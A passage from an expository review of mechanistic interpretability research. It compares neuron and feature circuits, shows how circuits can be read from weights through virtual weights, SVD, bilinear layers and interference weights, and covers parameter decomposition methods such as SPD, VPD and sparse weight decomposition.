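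Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 to test it. The model has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons. Circuits of about 200, counting a neuron separately at each token, were nearly perfectly faithful, and freezing those neurons removed almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Autoencoder features did about equally well, even though their circuits could include error nodes. Neurons were also competitive with features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

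But these circuits include only MLP neurons. The attention layers stayed intact during the test, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. The wiring between neurons is also complicated. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness. RelP's advantage was smaller when the nodes were whole heads and layers. On the MIB benchmark for Llama 3.1 8B, its average CMD was 0.08, the same as EAP's and slightly better than the 0.10 for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

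They also repeated the Dallas question on a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. Their method selected 257 neurons, after they excluded 12 that are active in almost any text. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions, and the 23 neurons fell into the same six groups as in Haiku, including Dallas, Texas and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer as expected for every group except "state". In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

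Some of the neurons in these circuits still have several meanings. One neuron in an agreement circuit has negative activations on plural subjects in English, which is relevant to the task, but positive activations on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another has positive activations on the English word "it" and negative activations on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Treating positive and negative activations as separate nodes helps, but it does not give every neuron a clear meaning.

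### Grouping neurons by their contributions

Learned components can group neurons by their effects instead of replacing them. Melander and colleagues did this with CODEC (Contribution Decomposition), which trains a sparse autoencoder on the channels' estimated contributions to the output instead of on their activations. The autoencoder rebuilds the contributions for each image from a few "modes", each a weighted group of channels. Melander and colleagues used only positive contributions for this step, so the modes leave out channels that lower the score.

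In the early layers of ResNet-50, channels that strongly raised the score in some parts of an image tended to lower it strongly in others. This link weakened in later layers, where a channel's effects were more often mainly positive or mainly negative.

Contribution modes also matched image classes better than modes from an autoencoder trained on activations, especially in intermediate layers, although neither autoencoder used class labels. Melander and colleagues tested the modes by removing channels. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels in a layer, chosen from the two best-matching modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the chosen channels, the network could recognise little besides black widows. Across the 1,000 classes, the same effect took fewer channels with contribution modes than with activation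 modes.

Modes can represent parts of objects as well as whole classes. Two modes closely associated with violins responded to features such as shiny wood and hands, including in images of other things. The removal tests worked less well in a vision transformer, and Melander and colleagues have not yet used the method to interpret a language model.

In the absolute-value network, CODEC would correctly ignore the disconnected copy of ReLU(x), whose contribution is always zero. But ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) never contribute on the same input, so the autoencoder would probably put them in separate modes. Each mode also belongs to a single layer, so the modes alone do not identify a circuit's edges.

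### Which nodes to choose

The argument that learned features give more compact circuits is weaker now than it was in 2024. Arora and colleagues' results cover only a few kinds of task, but they use the same agreement benchmark on which neurons had seemed to need far larger circuits. Neurons also have an advantage in faithfulness because they are part of the network and so need no error nodes. None of the computation is missing from the start, though a researcher can still choose the wrong neurons or misunderstand what they do.

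Features are probably still easier to interpret than neurons. Crowdworkers in Marks and colleagues' study rated features as more interpretable, but the "neurons" they compared them with included the output coordinates that Arora and colleagues criticise. Better evidence comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who compared transcoders with real MLP neurons after setting weak activations to zero. The transcoders scored higher on automated measures of interpretability. They also gave more complete graphs, but Arora and colleagues object that this comparison selected neurons by their activation, not by their effect on the output.

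Neurons come with the model, while learned features require additional training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one H100 processor, and one with 5 million features for the 9B version about 3,844 hours. Others can reuse a transcoder once it exists, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for building attribution graphs on popular open models. But a researcher who wants to follow a circuit through the model's training may need to train new features at each stage.

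For a new model, it therefore makes sense to start with neurons and train a transcoder if the resulting circuit is too hard to interpret. It is uncertain whether the transcoder would give a better explanation, because Arora and colleagues directly compared neurons only with sparse autoencoders. Their Dallas circuit resembles the one from the cross-layer transcoder, but the two circuits come from different language models.

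## What can be read directly from the weights of a dense network?

Patching and attribution graphs describe what a network does on the inputs a researcher has chosen. The weights are the same for every input, so a circuit read from them would hold in general, and finding it would not require a task, corrupted sentences or a second network. In the absolute-value network, the outgoing weights show that ReLU(−x) is part of the circuit and that the disconnected copy of ReLU(x), whose weight is zero, is not, even if every input in the researcher's data is positive. Larger networks are much harder to read this way, partly because they have so many weights and partly because the size of a weight is a poor guide to how much it matters.

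### Weights between units with known meanings

A weight of 0.3 means little without knowing what the two units it connects respond to. *Visualizing Weights* compares the problem to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which requires first naming the values stored in the registers. Olah and colleagues therefore worked out what individual neurons in InceptionV1 respond to before studying the connections between them.

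Some of these neurons detect curves, each at a different orientation. A 5×5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one, with one weight for each relative position in the image. When both prefer the same orientation, the positive weights trace out the curve, so the later neuron responds to short pieces of curve lying along a longer one. The weights from early detectors of the opposite orientation are negative along the same curve, and the pattern rotates with the preferred orientation. A larger circuit detects dog heads through separate pathways for heads facing left and right. These pathways inhibit each other, then both excite neurons that respond to heads facing either way.

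*Curve Circuits* (2021) tested the first of these readings by building curve detectors with hand-set weights that follow the same algorithm. These detectors responded to artificial curves across a range of sizes and orientations much as InceptionV1's neurons do. This is good evidence that the reading captures the main mechanism, although Olah and colleagues found many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. They also computed their grids by multiplying two layers of weights together, which ignores a ReLU between them.

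### Multiplying matrices along a path

In a transformer, the equivalent of these grids is the virtual weight, a product of matrices along a path through the residual stream. The shortest path runs directly from the current token to the output. W_E turns tokens into vectors and W_U turns the stream into scores, so the product W_U W_E is a table of how much each token adds to the score of every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues note that this path can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

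Each attention head in a one-layer model adds another path, with two tables of its own:

query-key: W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

output-value: W_U W_O W_V W_E

The first gives the attention score between every pair of tokens. The second gives the effect on every output score when the head attends to a given token. Together they describe patterns of the form "A … B C", in which the head attends from the current token B back to A and so makes C more likely.

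The query-key table doesn't fully determine attention, because a head exponentiates the scores of all the tokens so far and scales the results to add up to 1. A token with a score of 2 gets 88% of the attention if the only other token has a score of 0, but 12% if there is also a third token with a score of 4. Elhage and colleagues also left out MLP layers and normalisation.

The product W_O W_V can be informative even without translating its inputs and outputs into tokens. If the head reads a direction v from the residual stream and writes λv back, v is an eigenvector of the product with eigenvalue λ. The head copies the information in v if λ is positive and writes its opposite if λ is negative. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some heads with large negative eigenvalues attend mainly to the current token, and suggest that these heads may clear old information from the stream.

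Most paths in a deep model start and end at internal units, which are harder to describe in words. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, compared what one unit writes with what a later unit reads. When Oskin described the first by its effect on the final output and the second by the tokens that excite it at its own layer, the correlation between connected units was −0.02. Describing both in terms of the later unit's layer raised it to 0.28. This required averaging the model's internal states over many texts, so the method needs activations as well as weights.

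### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) can be applied to any matrix, whether or not anyone knows what its inputs and outputs mean. It rewrites the matrix as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The matrix maps an input along v₁ to an output along u₁, scaled by σ₁. The v directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the u directions, and keeping the k terms with the largest σ gives the best k-term approximation of the matrix. In GPT-2 small, an attention head's matrix W_O W_V has 589,824 entries but at most 64 non-zero terms, because the head passes everything through 64 dimensions. Rotating the residual stream rotates the directions but leaves every σ unchanged, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

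These directions need not correspond to features, though. For example, a matrix that reads the three features at 120 degrees to one another in two dimensions has two equal singular values of about 1.22, so any two perpendicular input directions give an equally valid decomposition. SVD can therefore return only two directions for three features, and neither direction has to match a feature. A large σ also shows only that the matrix would respond strongly to an input along that direction, and such an input may never occur.

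### What the activation function changes

Suppose two ReLU neurons connect one input to one output. Each neuron's path product is its incoming weight times its outgoing weight, +1.2 for one neuron and −1.1 for the other. Multiplying the two layers' weight matrices sums these products to 0.1, but the input's actual effect on the output depends on which neurons are active.

| Neurons that are on | Effect of raising the input by a small amount, per unit |
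|---|---|
| Both | 0.1 |
| Only the first | 1.2 |
| Only the second | −1.1 |
| Neither | 0 |

In the absolute-value network, the path products are +1 and −1, so they sum to zero even though x affects the output whenever x is nonzero. Each product is correct by itself, but a researcher has to run the network to know which ones to add.

GELU makes this harder because its slope changes gradually and its output falls as its input rises towards about −0.75. Oskin used the weights of a GPT-2-sized model to predict which tokens excite each neuron most. The predictions agreed with the true top eight tokens 59% of the time, 37 times the chance rate, but became worse than chance further down the list. In versions of the model whose activation functions always rise, agreement stayed high along the whole list. Oskin also found that what a neuron contributes depends about equally on its outgoing weights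 and on when it is active.

### Bilinear layers

Another option is to remove the activation function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, start from the gated layer used in most current language models and leave out its smooth function σ:

P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Here x is the input, and W, V and P are weight matrices. The layer is called bilinear because it multiplies two linear functions of the input. Every output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, and the weights for all outputs form a three-dimensional array, or tensor. Choosing one output direction picks out a symmetric matrix Q, and the output in that direction is

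xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where the v's are the perpendicular eigenvectors of Q and the λ's are their eigenvalues. No neuron switches on or off, so the same formula holds for every input.

A layer that multiplies two inputs, x₁ and x₂, shows how this works. Its matrix Q has eigenvalues of ½ and −½, and the formula becomes

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The layer acts like a logical AND because the two terms cancel when only one input is present, while the first term is larger when both are present with the same sign.

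Pearce and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. One of its features is active on negations such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". The matrix for this feature has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). An input feature for negative sentiment has little effect alone, but together with a negation it activates the output feature, so after "not" the layer changes a push towards words like "bad" into one towards words like "good". When the feature was active, the two main eigenvectors predicted its strength with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues chose this example by hand, but across three models, approximations from two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with most features.

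On handwritten digits, the eigenvectors look like strokes or whole digits, and a handful per digit preserve almost all of the accuracy. Weight decay shrinks the unimportant eigenvalues, which leaves fewer to examine, while dropout makes little difference. Pearce and colleagues also flattened the whole tensor into a matrix and applied SVD to find important output directions without choosing any in advance. The first direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one (mainly 5), but the results were no easier to interpret than those for individual digits.

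In their tests, bilinear models performed only slightly worse than models with SwiGLU, the usual gated layer. After the same number of passes through the data, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model had a loss of 1.321. After the same training time, the losses were 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for SwiGLU. They also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the smooth function during further training, which raised its loss by about 0.05.

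Bilinear layers are easier to read individually, but attention and normalisation are still nonlinear, and two bilinear layers in a row compute products of four inputs. In the language models, Pearce and colleagues also took their output directions from sparse autoencoders, which depend on data. Because eigenvectors must be perpendicular, they can mix overlapping features, much as SVD does.

### Interference weights

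Even a fully linear path between well-understood features can have a large but useless weight. With the three features at 120 degrees, a neuron that reads along one feature's direction has a virtual weight of 1 from that feature and −0.5 from each of the others. Only the weight of 1 is useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call weights like the other two interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. In one of their small models, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them.

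Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP neurons with transcoder features and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output scores, about 331 million in total. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

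They scored each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness estimates how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a direct weight w to an output token, this is

½w² · E[s²p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability the model gives to the token. With equal source activations, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 is about 180 times less effective than a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2. Sorting by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list for "IN" and brought up plausible endings in capital letters.

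A feature's largest weights sometimes show what it represents. A feature for Chinese text, for example, had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters. But a feature for line breaks in computer code had only a small weight from the line-break token. Its largest incoming weights came from positions in the text, and another path through attention almost cancelled their effect.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01. That leaves roughly 100 million weights, far more than the original model has parameters. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, so a better way of scoring the weights would probably not reduce this number much. Turner and colleagues think a different choice of features is more promising.

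### Using connections to predict a feature's effect

Weights can be more informative when combined with a little activation data. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment that ranks a feature's outgoing connections by virtual weight and co-activation, with the same kind of weighting that Ameisen and colleagues used to filter connections. When a model answers "green" to a question about the colour of grass, two of its active features seem to represent green. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "red", but suppressing the second has no effect. The first connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The second connects to features for colour codes in software, and suppressing it changes the answer when the question asks for green's code.

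The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they suppressed it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
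| The same, plus output tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream connections helped more than output tokens did, but the predictions were still poor. Ten groups are too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

### When every neuron takes part

All these methods work best if a few connections account for most of the computation. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) describes a small network whose computation is spread across many connections. The network receives 100 binary inputs, only three of which are 1 at a time, and has to compute the logical AND of each of the 4,950 pairs. It has 1,000 ReLU neurons, followed by a linear layer that outputs the answers.

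After training, each neuron's incoming weights had one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no visible pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight for both inputs, B1 only for the first, B2 only for the second, and C for neither. With a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs at zero, their outputs are

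| Class | Neither input on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To compute the AND of the two inputs, the readout adds the outputs of A and C, subtracts those of B1 and B2, and multiplies the result by 4. This gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Other active inputs add noise, but the readout averages over many neurons in each class. Every neuron contributes to every answer, and the classes are different for each pair. Newgas found the same arrangement even when the network had enough neurons to give each pair its own. Newgas estimates that averaging over all the neurons gives less noise than a known sparse design when few inputs are active, and weight decay also favours spreading a computation across neurons.

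A search for a small subgraph would fail on this network, because no small subgraph computes any of the answers accurately. The network still has a short explanation, which Newgas found by looking at how the weights are distributed. The example is artificial, with independent inputs and a very large readout layer, so it is evidence that training can produce dense circuits, but not that language models contain many of them.

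### When weights are enough

A researcher can determine from the weights alone what a connection is able to do, such as whether one unit has a direct path to another, or which output scores a head would raise if it attended to a particular token. Weights are also a good source of candidates, such as the 30 heads in GPT-2 small that Wang grouped by weights and then confirmed by ablation. If the path is linear and both ends are tokens or pixels, the researcher may only need to add a check that the connection matters on real inputs.

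For most circuits in a dense network, activations are needed to work out what the units represent, which neurons are on, and which virtual weights affect the output. Using activations makes the result depend on the chosen data again. In their note on interference weights, Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. If so, a weight that looks like noise on ordinary text could matter a lot on text designed to exploit it.

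## Can a network's weights be split into separate mechanisms?

A weight matrix usually serves many purposes at once, and its entries don't show which parts of it belong together. Singular value decomposition can divide the matrix, but the division doesn't depend on the network's inputs. Parameter decomposition uses those inputs to write the weights as a sum of components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. If each component carries out one mechanism, the components needed for a behaviour form its circuit, and researchers don't have to pick the behaviour before decomposing the weights.

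### Two ways to split one matrix

Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It stretches two directions without turning them: it multiplies (1, 1) by 3 and (1, −1) by 1. These are its eigenvectors, and they give one way to write the matrix as a sum (a semicolon separates the rows):

(2, 1; 1, 2) = (1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5)

Its columns give another:

(2, 1; 1, 2) = (2, 0; 1, 0) + (0, 1; 0, 2)

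Both sums are exact, and every component has rank one, so it reads from a single direction and writes to a single direction. The weights alone give no strong reason to prefer either split.

Now suppose the input is always (1, 0) or (0, 1). On (1, 0), the matrix outputs (2, 1). The first column component supplies all of this, so deleting the second would not change the output. The eigen-components supply (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so deleting either would change the output. The column split therefore uses one component per input, while the eigen split uses two. If the input were always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the eigen split would use one component per input and the column split would use two.

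### Faithful, minimal and simple

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three aims for a good split. The first is faithfulness, which here means that the components add up to the network's weights. This is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. The second is minimality, which means that the network should need as few components as possible on each input. The third is simplicity, which means that each component should have a low rank and occupy few layers. Without the third aim, treating the whole network as a single component would satisfy the other two.

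A component doesn't have to match a neuron, a head or a layer. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons in several layers, but together they form one component. Removing that component should leave the output unchanged on text that doesn't use the fact.

Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), turns each aim into a loss:

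- faithfulness: the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components
- minimality: the difference between the network's output and the output of the k most important components
- simplicity: Σ σᵖ, summed over the singular values σ of the components in use, with p between 0 and 1

For each input, APD estimates every component's effect from gradients, much as attribution patching does for edges. It then runs the network with only the top k components and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original. The simplicity loss encourages low-rank components. With p = ½, for example, singular values of 4 and 0 give a loss of 2, while 2 and 2 give about 2.83. But this loss also falls whenever a singular value shrinks, so the components tend to be too small.

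### Learned importance and random masks

APD needs a value for k before anyone knows how many mechanisms an input uses, and its gradient estimates can be wrong. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, avoid both problems with a method known as SPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

There can be more of these than the rank of the matrix. For each subcomponent, a small trained network predicts a causal importance g from how strongly the current activations point along v. An importance of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the output. An importance of 1 means that it has to stay. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

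m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on, and one with g = 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. The loss is

faithfulness + β₁(output error, all layers masked) + β₂(output error, one layer masked) + β₃ Σ gᵖ

The last term pushes every importance towards zero, and the two output errors push back when a subcomponent turns out to matter.

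The masks are random because a wrong decomposition can still produce the right output when everything unimportant is switched off at once. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional vector, and its inputs always lie along one of three directions 120 degrees apart. A decomposition could use three subcomponents that each copy one direction, and mark only the matching one as important. The output is then correct with the other two off, but 1.5 times the correct size with all three on, because the other two directions overlap with the input. Random masks expose this error, and so does the faithfulness loss, since the three subcomponents add up to 1.5 times the layer's true weights. The correct decomposition has two subcomponents, both needed on every input.

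Causal importance doesn't always mean that the output depends on a subcomponent. If two subcomponents supplied a and b in the earlier min(1, a + b) example, each would back up the other, and SPD could mark one as important and the other as removable. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that networks can compensate in this way.

### Tests on networks with known mechanisms

The first test for both methods was a small network that squeezes its input features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them:

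x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W matters only when its feature is present, so the columns are the natural mechanisms. The table shows how closely the recovered components matched the columns in direction (cosine similarity) and in length (the component's length divided by the column's). A perfect match scores 1 on both.

| Network | Direction, APD | Direction, SPD | Length, APD | Length, SPD |
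|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an extra copying layer | failed | 1.000 | failed | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an extra copying layer | failed | 1.000 | failed | 1.031 |

The extra layer copies its input unchanged, like the layer in the example of the three directions. SPD correctly used only two subcomponents for it in the smaller network and ten in the larger one.

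A harder test used a network with 50 ReLU neurons, trained to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs. Each function was spread over several neurons, and each neuron helped compute several functions. APD found a component for each function. Braun and colleagues tested these components by ablating half of them at a time. The output usually changed little when they kept the components for the active inputs, but changed a lot when they ablated those components. Some components also computed part of the function for a second input.

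SPD decomposed the same network differently. Like APD, it divided the neurons' incoming weights into 100 parts, one per function. But it treated the outgoing weights as a single mechanism of rank 50 that the network uses on every input, whereas APD had divided them into about 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that APD went wrong because k was badly chosen, but they say they had not known beforehand which answer was right. For the outgoing weights, there was therefore no independent answer to check the methods against, although SPD's version reproduces the computation more cleanly.

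Both methods could also follow functions spread over two layers, but APD struggled with more than two layers. SPD handled a three-layer version with 51 neurons and 102 functions, though its results on these deeper networks varied with the random starting point.

### From toy networks to language models

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted SPD to text and let the importance function attend to the other tokens. They did this because a function that looks at one token at a time might give the same importance to both uses of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", though the second probably matters more to what follows.

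They first decomposed a two-layer transformer that had learned a simple form of induction, copying the token after an earlier marker. SPD needed one subcomponent for each query and key matrix and for the first value matrix. The second value matrix needed 11, with about five active at a time, probably because it has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens. The decomposed model's output was almost identical to the original's, but the first layer's attention pattern differed more, with a KL divergence of 0.385 compared with 0.002 in the second layer. The training loss included errors only on the final token, which may have allowed the pattern to change elsewhere.

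They then applied the method to GPT-2 small with two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. Only 96 subcomponents were active. Suppressing two of them in the first MLP layer, one for "Kobe" and one for "Bryant", made "basketball" much less likely and left other facts largely intact. Suppressing one for "Woods" did the same for "golf", although the model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf. This is good evidence that these subcomponents help the model link each athlete to his sport. We can't infer much from it about the rest of GPT-2, because two sentences put few constraints on how to divide the weights.

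*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, presented the first decomposition of a whole language model, using a new method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. SPD's random masks may miss the rare combination that breaks the output, so VPD also searches for the masks that damage the output most. It adds a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often, and a remainder term that makes the parts sum exactly to the original weights.

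The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were ever in use, and on average 205 were important at each token. The table shows the model's loss on ordinary text with different subcomponents on and the remainder left out. The last column shows how far through training the original model had the same loss, as a share of total training compute.

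| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

An increase from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 79% of its former probability. That is a fairly small drop for so few parts, but it undoes most of what the model gained in the last 88% of its training. The decomposition also fails when the search for damaging masks runs longer. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that complete robustness would not be desirable, but the claim that parts are "removable in any combination" holds only for combinations that are not chosen too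 carefully to cause damage.

VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same MLP layers with the same number of active parts. Part of this advantage came from training VPD on the model's final output and the transcoders on each layer's output. When the Goodfire researchers matched the training objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, though it was more robust when testing differed from training. In ratings by a language model, VPD's subcomponents were about as coherent as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

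### Attention spread over several heads

VPD can describe attention layers, which transcoders leave out. The query matrices of all the heads in a layer stack into one large matrix, so a single rank-one subcomponent can supply part of the query in every head. The same goes for keys. In any one head, the attention score between a token with vector x and an earlier token with vector y is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

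score = Σ (v_q·x)(u_q·u_k)(v_k·y)

The first and last factors measure how strongly each token activates its subcomponent. The middle factor measures how well the two subcomponents match in that head, and in this model it also depends on the distance between the tokens.

In the second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* traces this attention to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that have large weights in several heads. A head-by-head analysis would attribute the behavior to the first head alone. Both subcomponents are important on more than 96% of tokens, and they match best at short distances. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others changed little. The heads then seem to copy mostly different information from those tokens, though the evidence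 for this is weaker.

Another query subcomponent can be active without being causally important. It is strongly active on verbs such as "is" and "seems", including in "she is", but it usually has high causal importance only after words like "it" or "there". Only those words activate matching key subcomponents, so after "she" the query subcomponent hardly affects where the head attends. A search based on activations alone would have grouped all these verbs together.

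Some evidence suggests that one can edit a model through its subcomponents. The Goodfire researchers used subcomponents to change how their model predicts emoticons. A hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuned the same model through selected subcomponents and got better results after switching to a single subcomponent whose description mentioned only German.

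### Sparse factors for larger models

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take a quicker route that works on much larger models. Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) approximates a matrix W by a product AB in which most entries of A and B are zero. Each unit between the two factors reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. SWD chooses the factors to minimise

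E‖hW − hAB‖²

where h is a vector of real activations and A and B together may have at most K non-zero entries. An algorithm borrowed from model compression improves A and B in turn. Researchers can then rank and ablate the units as they would neurons.

For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, SWD needed a few thousand tokens to get close to the original model's loss, while transcoders and a version of VPD needed about a million. Yan and colleagues compared circuits on four tasks, including the names task, using replacements whose losses differed by no more than 0.001. SWD's circuits preserved the behaviour with fewer non-zero connections, and fewer connections had to be ablated to destroy it. The same was true for single matrices in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and in Qwen3.5-27B.

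These comparisons favour SWD in two ways. First, they measure circuit size mainly by the number of non-zero connections, which only SWD limits directly, although SWD's circuits generally had fewer units as well. Second, the circuit results don't test VPD as it was designed. The original version never got close enough to GPT-2's loss to qualify, so Yan and colleagues used a modified version that reproduces the matrix's output instead of the model's.

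Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small was harder because the errors accumulate. The loss was 3.90, and further training of the non-zero entries reduced it to 3.44. A model trained with sparse weights from the start reached 3.45 with the same number of active weights, 26.77 million. SWD used 20.6 million tokens and that model used 2.9 billion, but the SWD count excludes GPT-2's original training text.

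SWD also doesn't measure how many units each input needs. In the 2-by-2 example, the column split has 6 non-zero numbers in its factors and the eigen split has 8, so SWD would select the columns even if the inputs were always (1, 1) or (1, −1). The row split also has 6, although the input (1, 0) would need both row components. A unit with few connections is easier to trace but isn't necessarily a separate mechanism. Yan and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that every unit is independent or has a single meaning.

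### Is the split affordable, and is it the right one?

The most obvious objection to APD was that each of its components is as large as the whole network. The matrices that VPD decomposed have about 28 million weights, so 38,912 full-sized components would need about 1.1 trillion numbers, while the same number of rank-one subcomponents needs at most 150 million. In their announcement (narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026), the Goodfire researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready" to use on models people care about. Memory may no longer prevent this, but a model with 67 million parameters is still tiny, and Yan and colleagues' trouble with a single GPT-2 matrix suggests that the method won't transfer to other models without careful tuning.

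SPD's settings can also change how it splits the weights. In the network with 50 neurons, a low β₃ made SPD treat several subcomponents as important for the same function, while a high β₃ broke the outgoing weights into about 100 pieces, much as APD had. Bushnaq and colleagues have a reason to prefer the setting in between, because the output errors rise when β₃ is too high. The same check can be run on any network, but the result may be less clear in a language model, where no setting reproduces the output perfectly.

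Even with ideal settings, the split may not be unique. If a network always uses two directions together, any other pair that spans the same plane will work equally well. The 50 subcomponents of the outgoing weights could likewise be replaced by others that span the same space. This is harmless if they form one mechanism, but it is a problem if two separate mechanisms are always in use. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer that are all active on every token.

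The number of parts seems to be stable. When the Goodfire researchers gave VPD between half and four times as many subcomponents, it used about the same number, while larger transcoders kept splitting their features into narrower ones. This is evidence against arbitrary splitting, though it doesn't show that separate runs find the same subcomponents.

The last difficulty is assembling rank-one subcomponents into mechanisms, which may span several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues propose grouping subcomponents that tend to be important on the same inputs. In their toy networks, the groups were easy to see. For the language model, the Goodfire researchers developed a clustering method but rarely used it, because most subcomponents made sense individually. They worked out by hand which query and key subcomponents belong together.

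Grouping by importance is better than grouping by activation, because importance depends on effects. In the absolute-value network, a subcomponent holding only the incoming weight of the disconnected copy would have zero importance on every input. But grouping by importance can still split the circuit formed by ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Their incoming weights, 1 and −1, could form a single rank-one subcomponent that is always important, or two that are each important for one sign of x. In both versions, one subcomponent is important on each input, so SPD's importance penalty doesn't distinguish them. VPD's penalty on frequent use favours the second version, and a method that groups subcomponents by joint importance would then put the two halves in different groups.

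## Are circuits clearer in networks trained with few non-zero weights?

Splitting a dense network's weights into mechanisms is hard because ordinary training does nothing to keep them apart. Researchers can instead train the network to have few connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers that predict Python code. The string-closing circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges comes from one of their models. Their circuits are unusually small and complete, but later work has raised doubts about whether their search always finds the mechanism the model uses.

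### Keeping only the largest weights

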